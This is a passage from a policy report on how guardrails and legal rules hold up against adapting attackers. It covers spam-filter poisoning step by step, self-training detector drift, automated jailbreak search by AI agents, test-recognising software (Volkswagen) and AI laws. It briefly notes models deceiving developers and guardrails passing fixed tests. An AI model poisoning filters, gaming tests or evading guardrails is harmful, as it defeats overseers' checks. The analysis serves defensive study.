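Defenders can also publish how a system works in general but limit what attackers learn from each attempt. Moni, Salahudeen and Somayaji (2014), in *The Malware Author Testing Challenge*, modelled an antivirus company that gives each customer a random part of its list of known threats. Malware writers can be customers too, so they test each draft on their own copy and release it only if it passes. In the paper's example, the company does best by giving each customer about 88 percent of the list. A draft that uses a known exploit then has three possible outcomes:

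| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The writer's own copy catches it | 88.1% |
| It passes the writer's test, but the victim's copy catches it | 10.5% |
| It gets past both | 1.4% |

If everyone had the full list, no known exploit would get through. Hiding part of it improves the company's score only because the example assigns much more value to catching malware on a victim's computer than to making the writer discard a draft. If the two had equal value, giving everyone the full list would score best under the paper's formula. The improvement in the overall score is also small, from −0.95 to −0.89. Most of the loss comes from exploits the company doesn't know about, which hiding the list does nothing to stop.

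Moni and colleagues point out that hiding detections would also make it harder for honest testers to judge a product. AI developers can instead hide only a guardrail's confidence scores, which has fewer drawbacks. Ordinary users don't need to know how close a request came to being blocked, and developers can still give the scores to trusted testers.

### When AI agents do the searching

AI agents can try many variations of an attack, see which ones fail and revise them with little human work. This lowers c, and the rules that lasted only because nobody bothered to get round them are likely to fail first. The spammer who loses $17 would ignore the rule if adapting cost $500, but would adapt if an agent could make the change for $5.

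Software exploits already seem to take much less time and money to produce. Ablon and Bogart found in 2017 that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, as cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). In *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced a working attack on a known Linux flaw in roughly a day for under $2,000. These figures cover different exploits, so they don't give an exact rate of decline. They also don't measure the cost of getting past AI safeguards, though AISI's automated jailbreak technique and FAR.AI's $58 search show that programs can do much of that work too.

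Agents help attackers overcome some obstacles much more than others. They can rewrite a message almost for free, but a spammer who removes the link to a shop still loses the sale. An agent may be able to fill in the forms for a new account, but the attacker still needs a phone number or identity document that the company will accept, and still risks arrest.

Most of the effort in a jailbreak goes into finding one, since disguising the request barely reduced the accuracy of the answers in AISI's tests. A fixed guardrail that checks only the text is therefore especially vulnerable when searching gets easier. Identity checks and account bans should last longer, because the attacker can lose an account with each failed attempt, and an agent can't easily replace it.

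## What does constant updating cost, and how does it fail?

Updating guardrails more often, the obvious response if AI agents make fixed ones easier to beat, has its own risks. Attackers can tamper with the examples a guardrail learns from, and a faulty update can do more damage than the attack it targets.

### Poisoning a spam filter

To poison a learning system, an attacker slips examples into its training data that make it learn the wrong thing. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how to do this to SpamBayes, one of the learning filters mentioned earlier. Their attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people turn it off, which lets ordinary spam through. The attack works like this:

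1. The attacker sends messages packed with everyday words, such as "meeting" and "invoice".
2. The messages are unwanted, so the recipients correctly label them as spam.
3. At the next retraining, perhaps a week later, the filter finds these words in more spam than before and raises their scores.
4. Legitimate messages that contain the words now look more like spam.

SpamBayes starts from this score for each word:

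score = (H × s)/(H × s + S × h)

Here S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and s and h are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose S and H are both 5,000, and "meeting" appears in 10 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain "meeting", the score rises to 0.52, and the word no longer helps a legitimate message get through.

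Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. When these messages made up 1 percent of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36 percent of legitimate messages. Messages filled with words from an English dictionary did less damage because they lacked slang and common misspellings.

The attack is less subtle than you would expect from the 1 percent figure, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2 percent of the training messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined, so an operator could have noticed them by their size.

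A second attack needs far fewer words. A company that wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send the customer spam that names the rival, its products and its staff, so that the filter learns to treat those names as signs of spam. An attacker who guessed 30 percent of the words in a message changed how SpamBayes classified it 60 percent of the time.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One trains the filter on a small sample with and without each new message, and rejects the message if it causes many more mistakes. It caught every message from the dictionary attacks and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't detect the attack on the rival's bid, because that attack does its harm only when the bid arrives. The other defence recalculates the filter's cut-off scores at each retraining. It stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam,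 but nearly all the real spam ended up in an "unsure" category that users would have to sort by hand.

Later work suggests that some systems can manage poisoning. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes sorting the spam examples into groups before the filter learns from them, which separated almost all the poisoned messages from the genuine spam. *SpamDam* (2024) tested a detector for spam text messages that learns from reports on social media. When the simulated attacker reported harmless messages as spam, the share of spam the detector caught fell by at most 1.6 percent at the poisoning rates the researchers considered realistic, and false positives hardly changed.

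An AI developer that retrains a guardrail on user reports or live conversations faces the same risk. The risk depends on how much of the training data outsiders can supply and whether anyone checks it.

### Detectors that learn from their own labels

Training a detector on its own labels can also make it less accurate, even without any help from an attacker. Suppose the detector blocks every request that scores above 0.5, and it gives a new kind of jailbreak a score of 0.3. It labels the jailbreak harmless, and after training on that label it may score the same jailbreak at 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would have caught the jailbreak before retraining, but would now miss it. False positives can reinforce themselves in the same way, because a harmless medical question that the detector blocks becomes a training example of a harmful one.

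Self-training worked well in *JailbreaksOverTime* because most new jailbreaks resembled old ones. A wholly new kind of attack may not resemble anything the detector recognises, in which case the detector labels every copy harmless and then trains on those labels.

The detector's own records won't show the problem, because a developer who calculates the miss rate from the detector's labels will always get zero. People have to label some of the requests, including ones the detector labeled safe, and this is slow when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is a missed jailbreak, someone who reads 1,000 random requests has about a 10 percent chance of seeing one.

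Reading only the requests the detector is unsure about takes less work, but it misses attacks that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence. A separate check on the model's answers can catch some of these attacks, because a disguised request may still produce an obviously dangerous answer.

### False alarms and staff time

Even a very accurate guardrail can refuse far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, including 1,000 jailbreak attempts. With a false negative rate of 5 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the guardrail stops 950 attacks and wrongly refuses about 10,000 harmless requests. If an update doubled the false positive rate, the guardrail would refuse about 10,000 more harmless requests a day and stop at most 50 more attacks.

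Training against new jailbreaks can make a guardrail refuse more harmless requests, as happened with DARWIN when its training left out disguised harmless requests. Whether the extra refusals are worth it depends on the type of misuse being stopped. Stopping 50 attempts to get help with a biological weapon might justify refusing 10,000 harmless requests, but stopping 50 rude jokes wouldn't.

Someone also has to investigate the alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites earlier research on a security team that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Almost half were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. At one minute each, 24,000 alerts would take 400 hours to investigate, or an eight-hour day for 50 people.

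Automation doesn't remove all this work, and even Sangfor's SESG system needs staff to confirm each new threat.

### Exceptions that nobody removes

Adding an exception to a rule is an easy way to stop a false alarm. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to these exceptions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding signs of attack in computer logs. Security teams around the world use and contribute to it.

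One rule raises an alert when a program gains access to the part of Windows that handles passwords. In November 2021, a maintainer exempted a standard Windows program from the rule because it was causing false alarms. The exemption was reasonable, but it had no expiry date.

Over nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exceptions remained after three years. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 broader. Maintainers did adapt these rules, but much of the adaptation consisted of exempting more activity.

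Many exceptions are easy for attackers to use. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran looked at 5,336 exceptions that depend on a file's name or location. A program with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1 percent of them, often just by using the right filename. Another 33 percent require access to a protected folder, so an attacker would first have to gain more control of the computer.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions last because people usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception stops the alert. The timing fits, since about half of the removals happened within six months and very few after two years. Maintainers also didn't seem to prioritize the riskiest exceptions. Exceptions to a rule that was the only one covering a type of attack lasted about as long as the others, but there were only 71 of them, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

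The study didn't observe any attackers or what individual organisations do with the rules after downloading them. A manual check confirmed 48 of 58 cases that its software had identified as new exceptions. But the software also missed some kinds of narrowing, such as replacing two specific exceptions with one broad one, so the true imbalance may be larger.

An AI guardrail could accumulate exceptions in the same way. For example, if a developer exempted requests that mention a university security course, anyone could claim to be taking one. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving each exception a review date and first reviewing those that are both broad and easy to satisfy. In SigmaHQ, that would mean starting with 657 of the 5,336 exceptions.

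### When the update is the accident

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run essential services. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

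CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the cause. The company's software runs partly in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. To respond quickly to new attacks, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection patterns without changing the program itself. In February 2024, it introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no trouble at first because every pattern accepted anything in the last field. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value there. The program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

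CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern, but all 12 of its automated test cases accepted anything in the last field. A separate program that checked new files was designed on the assumption that the 21st value would be there. The company also didn't release the file in stages. A staged release could have revealed the fault on a small number of computers.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Recovery took much longer. On 29 July, the company reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online. It has since added staged releases and let customers choose when to receive new files.

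Staged releases slow repairs. If a new bypass appears 30 days after each fix, an extra day of testing lengthens the repair time from one day to two and raises the exposure share from 3.2 to 6.3 percent. That increase seems acceptable to avoid a mass outage. But if a new bypass appears one day after each fix, the same delay raises the share from 50 to 67 percent.

The pressure to patch software quickly is growing as AI finds more flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

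On 17 November, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost the use of an internal network for classified communications. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language used by many websites. He told Fox News that the patching had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The NSA said only that the outage happened during scheduled routine maintenance.

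*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Clayton's explanation was correct. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had helped find the PHP flaws behind the previous month's alert, but Matishak writes that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw involved in the NSA's outage. The link between AI and this outage is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

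Organisations can't safely avoid the problem by delaying updates. Google has warned that attackers use AI to work out which flaws security patches fix, so a published patch can help them attack computers that don't have it yet.

A bad guardrail update is unlikely to crash anyone's computer, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can quickly restore the previous version. But it could make the model refuse harmless requests from millions of people, or reopen an old weakness that nobody notices for weeks.

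### What does a certificate cover?

Constant updates create a problem for any law that requires a safeguard to pass a test before release, because the safeguard in use soon differs from the one that passed. CrowdStrike had each version of its Windows program certified through a Microsoft testing programme. The tests used the latest pattern files available at the time, but the file that caused the crash was released later as configuration data and didn't need a new certificate.

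An AI guardrail might change even more. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its classifiers every 24 hours. If an assessor needs 30 days to test a version, the developer will have made about 30 updates before the certificate arrives. Retraining can also alter how a classifier handles requests unrelated to the new attack, so even a routine update may undo something the assessor checked.

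A law that required approval before each update would delay every repair. If a new bypass appeared 30 days after each fix, adding a 30-day approval to a one-day repair would raise the share of time the system is exposed from 3.2 to 51 percent.

Another option is to approve the process for making updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, under its 2025 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. Some changes outside the plan still need a new application.

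For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain its tumour-detection software on scans from additional hospitals, provided the new version finds at least as many tumours in a fixed test and raises no more false alarms. The FDA would review the test and the pass mark in advance, and the manufacturer would keep records of each update.

Other countries may also adopt such plans. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how agencies could do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The approach to devices that use generative AI is less settled. That month, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

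The comparison with AI safeguards is imperfect because tumours don't change their appearance to fool a scanner. A device maker can often predict what it will need to change, whereas a guardrail's developer may have to respond within hours to an attack nobody expected. A plan for a guardrail would therefore need less detail about the content of each update and more about the tests the update must pass, who labels the training data, and how the developer can reverse a mistake. The tests would also need new attacks, or the guardrail could keep passing them while getting worse in practice.

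An auditor can also approve a process that has a hidden fault. In early 2024, CrowdStrike could have shown an auditor its test cases and its program for checking new files. The auditor might have noticed that the company didn't release pattern files in stages, but would probably have missed the fault involving the 21st field without testing the software itself. Auditors of AI safeguards would likewise need to test the version in use on the day of the audit, preferably without warning the developer.

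## What happened when the law itself fixed the requirement?

Legal requirements usually take longer to change than spam filters or guardrails do. The table compares five well-documented cases from the United States:

| Requirement | Response | Time to the response | Time until the requirement changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for senders of commercial e-mail, 2004 | Nearly all spammers ignored them | None | Main duties unchanged after almost 23 years |
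| Guidance favouring complex passwords, 2004 | Users chose predictable patterns | Not measured | 13 years |
| Limits on chips exported to China, October 2022 | Nvidia designed chips just below the limits | About a month | One year |
| Limits on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars | Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test | In place when sales began in 2008 | About seven years, for the test |
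| Deadlines for patching a list of exploited flaws, 2021 | Agencies met more deadlines than other organisations but missed many | Varied by flaw | About a day for the list, four and a half years for the deadlines |

The five cases chosen here can't show how fast legal rules fail in general. Most became famous because something went wrong, and a rule that worked for 30 years would have attracted less research.

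### A spam law that spammers ignored

The CAN-SPAM Act took effect on 1 January 2004. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces the act, says commercial e-mail must have accurate sender information and subject lines, a working way to opt out and a physical address. Senders have ten business days to act on an opt-out request.

In the first week of 2004, the filtering company MX Logic checked more than 1,000 unsolicited commercial messages and found three that complied with the CAN-SPAM Act, according to The Register's *CAN-SPAM means we can spam* (2004). It then examined 10,000 messages a week, and compliance in those samples fell to 0.54 percent in July and rose to 7 percent in December, according to Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005).

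Well-known companies behaved differently. In early 2004, Jupiter Research tracked e-mail from 55 large advertisers and found working opt-outs in 96 percent of the messages, according to MediaPost's *Can-Spam Has Yet To Seal Lid On Spam Problem*. This test was easier than MX Logic's because it covered only one of the law's duties. Many of these companies may also have offered opt-outs before the law required them. But a company with a public address and a reputation had more reason to comply than a spammer who was hard to trace.

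Most spammers therefore didn't need to look for a loophole. The FTC had brought only 21 cases under the Act by late 2005, Chief Marketer reported, so the expected penalty for ignoring the law was probably small. Full compliance wouldn't have stopped spam either, because the Act lets senders keep emailing people until they opt out.

MX Logic classified 77 percent of the e-mail it handled in 2004 as spam (Government Technology) and 67 percent in 2005 (Out-Law). The FTC told Congress that the law was helping, but conceded that better filters might explain more of the decline (Mark, 2005, *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working*). The decline didn't continue for long, and by 2017 Cisco still put spam at 65 percent of all e-mail (Krebs on Security, 2017).

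The FTC was reviewing its rules under the Act at the time. In 2019 it decided to keep them unchanged.

### Passwords that met the rules

Password rules bind ordinary users, who mostly want to get on with their work. In 2004 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance for federal agencies, and many other organisations copied it. The guidance estimated that requiring capitals and non-letters added six bits of strength to a password. Each bit doubles the guesses an attacker needs, so six bits would multiply them by 64.

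That estimate understated how predictably people respond. Someone told to add a capital, a number and a symbol often turns "summer" into "Summer1!", and an attacker who knows this can try such patterns first. In 2010, Weir and colleagues tested NIST's measure by running password-guessing programs on leaked passwords, including a set of 32 million. They found that it wasn't a valid measure of the security a password rule provides.

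Many organisations also made people change their passwords every few months, to lock out anyone who had stolen an old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), studied more than 7,700 old accounts at a university that required a change every three months. Given a user's previous password and unlimited guesses, their program could work out the next one within seconds for 41 percent of the passwords. For 17 percent of accounts, it needed fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a login page. The study included only accounts where the researchers had already cracked an earlier password, so people with stronger passwords may have done better.

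NIST reversed its advice in 2017. It told organisations not to require particular kinds of characters, and to require a new password only when there was evidence that someone had stolen the old one, rather than at regular intervals. It also told them to reject any password on a list of common or stolen ones. Organisations can add to such a list as new thefts come to light, so NIST partly replaced a static rule with one that can be updated. In 2025 it went from advising against the old requirements to prohibiting them.

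Bill Burr, who wrote the 2004 guidance, told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he regretted much of it. He'd had little data on real passwords and had relied partly on a paper from the 1980s. The rule lasted 13 years even though its basis was weak from the start, and copies of it lasted longer. The payment card industry's security standard, which binds merchants by contract, required password changes every 90 days until 2022, when it began to allow an alternative only for organisations that continuously assess the risk to each account.

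### Chips designed to fit the export rules

On 7 October 2022, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation
- a total data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to other chips

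Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600. By early November, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a link speed of 400. Slower links make it harder to use thousands of chips together, so the rule had some effect, but it didn't keep Chinese developers from training strong models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a later chip designed to comply with the same rule.

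The government rewrote the thresholds on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link speed condition and added performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The new rules covered the A800 and H800, as well as chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,368 with a density of 2.9, just under both limits. Its link speed was 900, more than twice the A800's, because the new rules no longer limited link speed. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them.

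In the first round, Nvidia's A800 became public about 31 days after the original rule, and the government announced the rule's replacement 344 days later. The gap was therefore open for roughly 92 percent of that 375-day period. However, Nvidia probably had more than 31 days to prepare, because the government had written to it about licences for the A100 in late August 2022.

Nvidia was a lawful company selling a product that the rules allowed, so its case is closest to that of AI developers, who also have lawyers and a reason to stay within the rules. If an AI law applies only above a fixed number, some of them will probably build products just below it. Only part of Nvidia's case applies to people who misuse AI. A jailbreaker usually has to find a guardrail's limits by trial and error, whereas Nvidia could read the exact numbers and have its engineers design for them. But Nvidia also stopped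 selling the chips when the rules changed, which a spammer wouldn't have done.

### Cars that recognised the test

A performance-based standard should be harder to design around, because it demands a result instead of a particular measure. US rules limited a car's nitrogen oxide emissions to 0.07 grams per mile over its full useful life. But the official test always ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following the same published sequence of speeds.

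Volkswagen wrote software to detect this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars used their full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that about 482,000 cars sold in the country since 2008 had this software, and that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

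Such software was already illegal, and a lower limit wouldn't have exposed it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, while the third car, a BMW, generally met it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars, but California's regulator retested them and found their emissions still too high. The company admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, after regulators said they wouldn't approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

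The EPA then changed its testing within a week. It told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions they could expect in normal driving, but it didn't say which conditions it would use. This required no change to the emissions limit or the statute.

Europe took longer. Officials started work on a road test in 2011, but it became mandatory for new models only in September 2017, and at first it allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The weakness of fixed tests had been known since at least 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled US claims that their engines passed the laboratory test but polluted far more on the highway.

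A guardrail trained on the published prompts of a fixed jailbreak test can pass it without any deliberate cheating. The EPA's solution should help here too, because a company can't prepare for the exact conditions of a test it hasn't seen.

### A list of flaws that changes every week

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can set new requirements for federal agencies much faster than Congress can. In November 2021 it ordered most civilian agencies to fix every flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), normally within two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. CISA could add flaws to the catalogue without issuing a new order, so the standard was continuously updated.

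A flaw qualified for the catalogue if it had a number in the international CVE register of software vulnerabilities, reliable evidence that attackers were using it, and a clear remedy. CISA's order, *BOD 22-01*, says the agency updates the catalogue within 24 hours of learning of an attack. Even so, CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have started using it. By CISA's figures, of the flaws that attackers ever exploit, they use 42 percent on the day of disclosure and half within two days. A two-week deadline can therefore leave a system open to attack for much of the most dangerous period.

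The order seems to have sped up repairs. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used internet scans by the security company Bitsight to compare federal agencies with organisations that didn't have to obey the order. Agencies fixed 63 percent more of the listed flaws on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies finished on time in 53.6 percent of cases and other organisations in 34.2 percent.

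The comparison is useful because both groups had the same flaws to fix, but only one was legally required to fix them. It would be stronger with data from before 2021, since federal agencies may already have been faster. The scans also covered only systems visible from the internet and about a fifth of the catalogue.

Edwards also found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. Much of this gap may reflect severity rather than the list, because nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30 percent of the rest, and people tend to fix critical flaws first. Organisations still fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, but they fixed medium flaws at almost the same speed whether listed or not. Knowing that attackers are using a flaw is also a good reason to fix it, even without a deadline.

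An updated list can grow faster than people can act on it. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, cites figures from Verizon and the security company Qualys on organisations in general, most of which have no legal duty to follow the list:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Listed flaws left entirely unfixed | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

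The number of cases to fix rose 78 percent, to 527 million. Teams still took a median of nine days on the cases they closed, so they seem to have worked about as fast as before but reached a smaller share of the total.

CISA replaced the order on 10 June 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the new order, BOD 26-04, revokes the 2021 one but keeps the catalogue as one of four factors that determine how urgent a repair is. The other three are whether the system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. CISA (2026) said that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

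Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and they must check whether someone has already broken in. The least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. At one large agency, 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

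Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules. It's therefore too early to say whether the new order works better than the old one. CISA was already setting very short deadlines before December. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away.

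Under the new order, the deadline can also start before CISA lists a flaw, when an agency records that one of its own systems has it. A rule like this could reward agencies for not looking for flaws. Sistany argues that it can work here because CISA had already required agencies to report their flaws through a shared dashboard, mostly automatically, so CISA would notice if an agency stopped looking. CISA can't similarly see what software companies know about flaws in their own products.

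The catalogue also depends on work outside CISA, because a flaw needs a CVE number to be listed and the non-profit organisation MITRE runs the numbering programme under a government contract. In April 2025, CISA extended that contract for 11 months, hours before it was due to lapse, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* reports that the whole agreement was worth $57.8 million. If the numbering had stopped, the order would have remained in force, but CISA might have had to change its criteria before it could list newly discovered flaws. A continuously updated standard therefore needs secure funding for everyone who keeps it current. In January 2026, the programme's board heard that there would be no funding gap that March and that planning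 extended well beyond it, according to longform.social.

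## How do current AI laws and standards deal with changing attacks?

US federal agencies have three days to fix the most urgent software flaws, but none of the main AI laws sets a similar deadline for fixing a jailbreak. Most require developers to test their safeguards, monitor for problems and correct them, but let each developer decide how quickly. China sets more numerical requirements than anyone else, but they cover maintaining filters and test questions rather than fixing jailbreaks.

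### Broad duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with attacks in two places. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. According to the Act's text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, developers must also, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. A filter that nobody maintains would probably not meet these requirements.

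Article 15 lists kinds of attack rather than particular techniques, so it doesn't need an amendment for each new technique. But a developer can't tell from it whether missing 5 percent of attacks is acceptable, or whether to retrain a detector every month or every year. The article requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks that would help answer such questions. Developers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, as the Commission's *Article 15* page explains, but a figure measured at release can go out of date.

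In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues interpret both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. They separate changes caused by an adversary from natural ones, such as a shift in the data. This is close to the distinction between adaptation and drift. The Act's duty to perform consistently seems to cover both kinds of change. If so, a fraud detector that isn't updated could breach the duty just because shopping habits had changed.

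Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A major reason was that Europe's standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that are supposed to define "appropriate" for developers.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025. It requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to reduce the serious risks they find, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The evaluation duty becomes stricter as testing methods improve, though developers and regulators may disagree about what counts as "state of the art" at a given time.

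A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories promise safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, and they report to the EU's AI Office on each model's risks. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A newly discovered universal jailbreak could be such a reason.

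The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the regulator, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The developer can take longer to fix the problem. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm probably wouldn't count as a serious incident.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore decide that an outdated safeguard breaches Article 55 without an amendment to the Act, but it would have to make that case against each developer separately.

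### Plans that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a management-based requirement. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a very large model must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. It must review the plan at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a significant change, publish the new version with a justification. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

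SB 53 doesn't specify any safeguard that could become obsolete, but it sets no minimum standard for how effective safeguards must be. A developer that promised to fix jailbreaks within a day could extend the deadline to a month, publish its reasons and still comply.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. It doesn't cover a universal jailbreak that has not yet led to harm, so the state may hear about one only from the press.

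New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the usual reporting time to 72 hours and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Companies began publishing these plans voluntarily in September 2023, before the laws were passed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies that had done so. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants a federal law, thinks such plans are too weak a basis for regulation. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, but argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its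 own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years.

The argument fits the American laws better than the European one, since Article 55 requires developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. But the EU hasn't settled how far developers must reduce those risks, so the practical difference may be small until the Commission decides some cases.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US government's new name for AI, uses the same approach without any legal force. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks for four layers of control:

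1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

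The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the accord, lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law. President Trump called the accord morally binding.

The companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by that date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

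Because the minimum standards are internal, each company could set different ones. An auditor might confirm that two companies follow their own rules, even if one fixes jailbreaks in a day and the other takes a month.

### China's numerical targets

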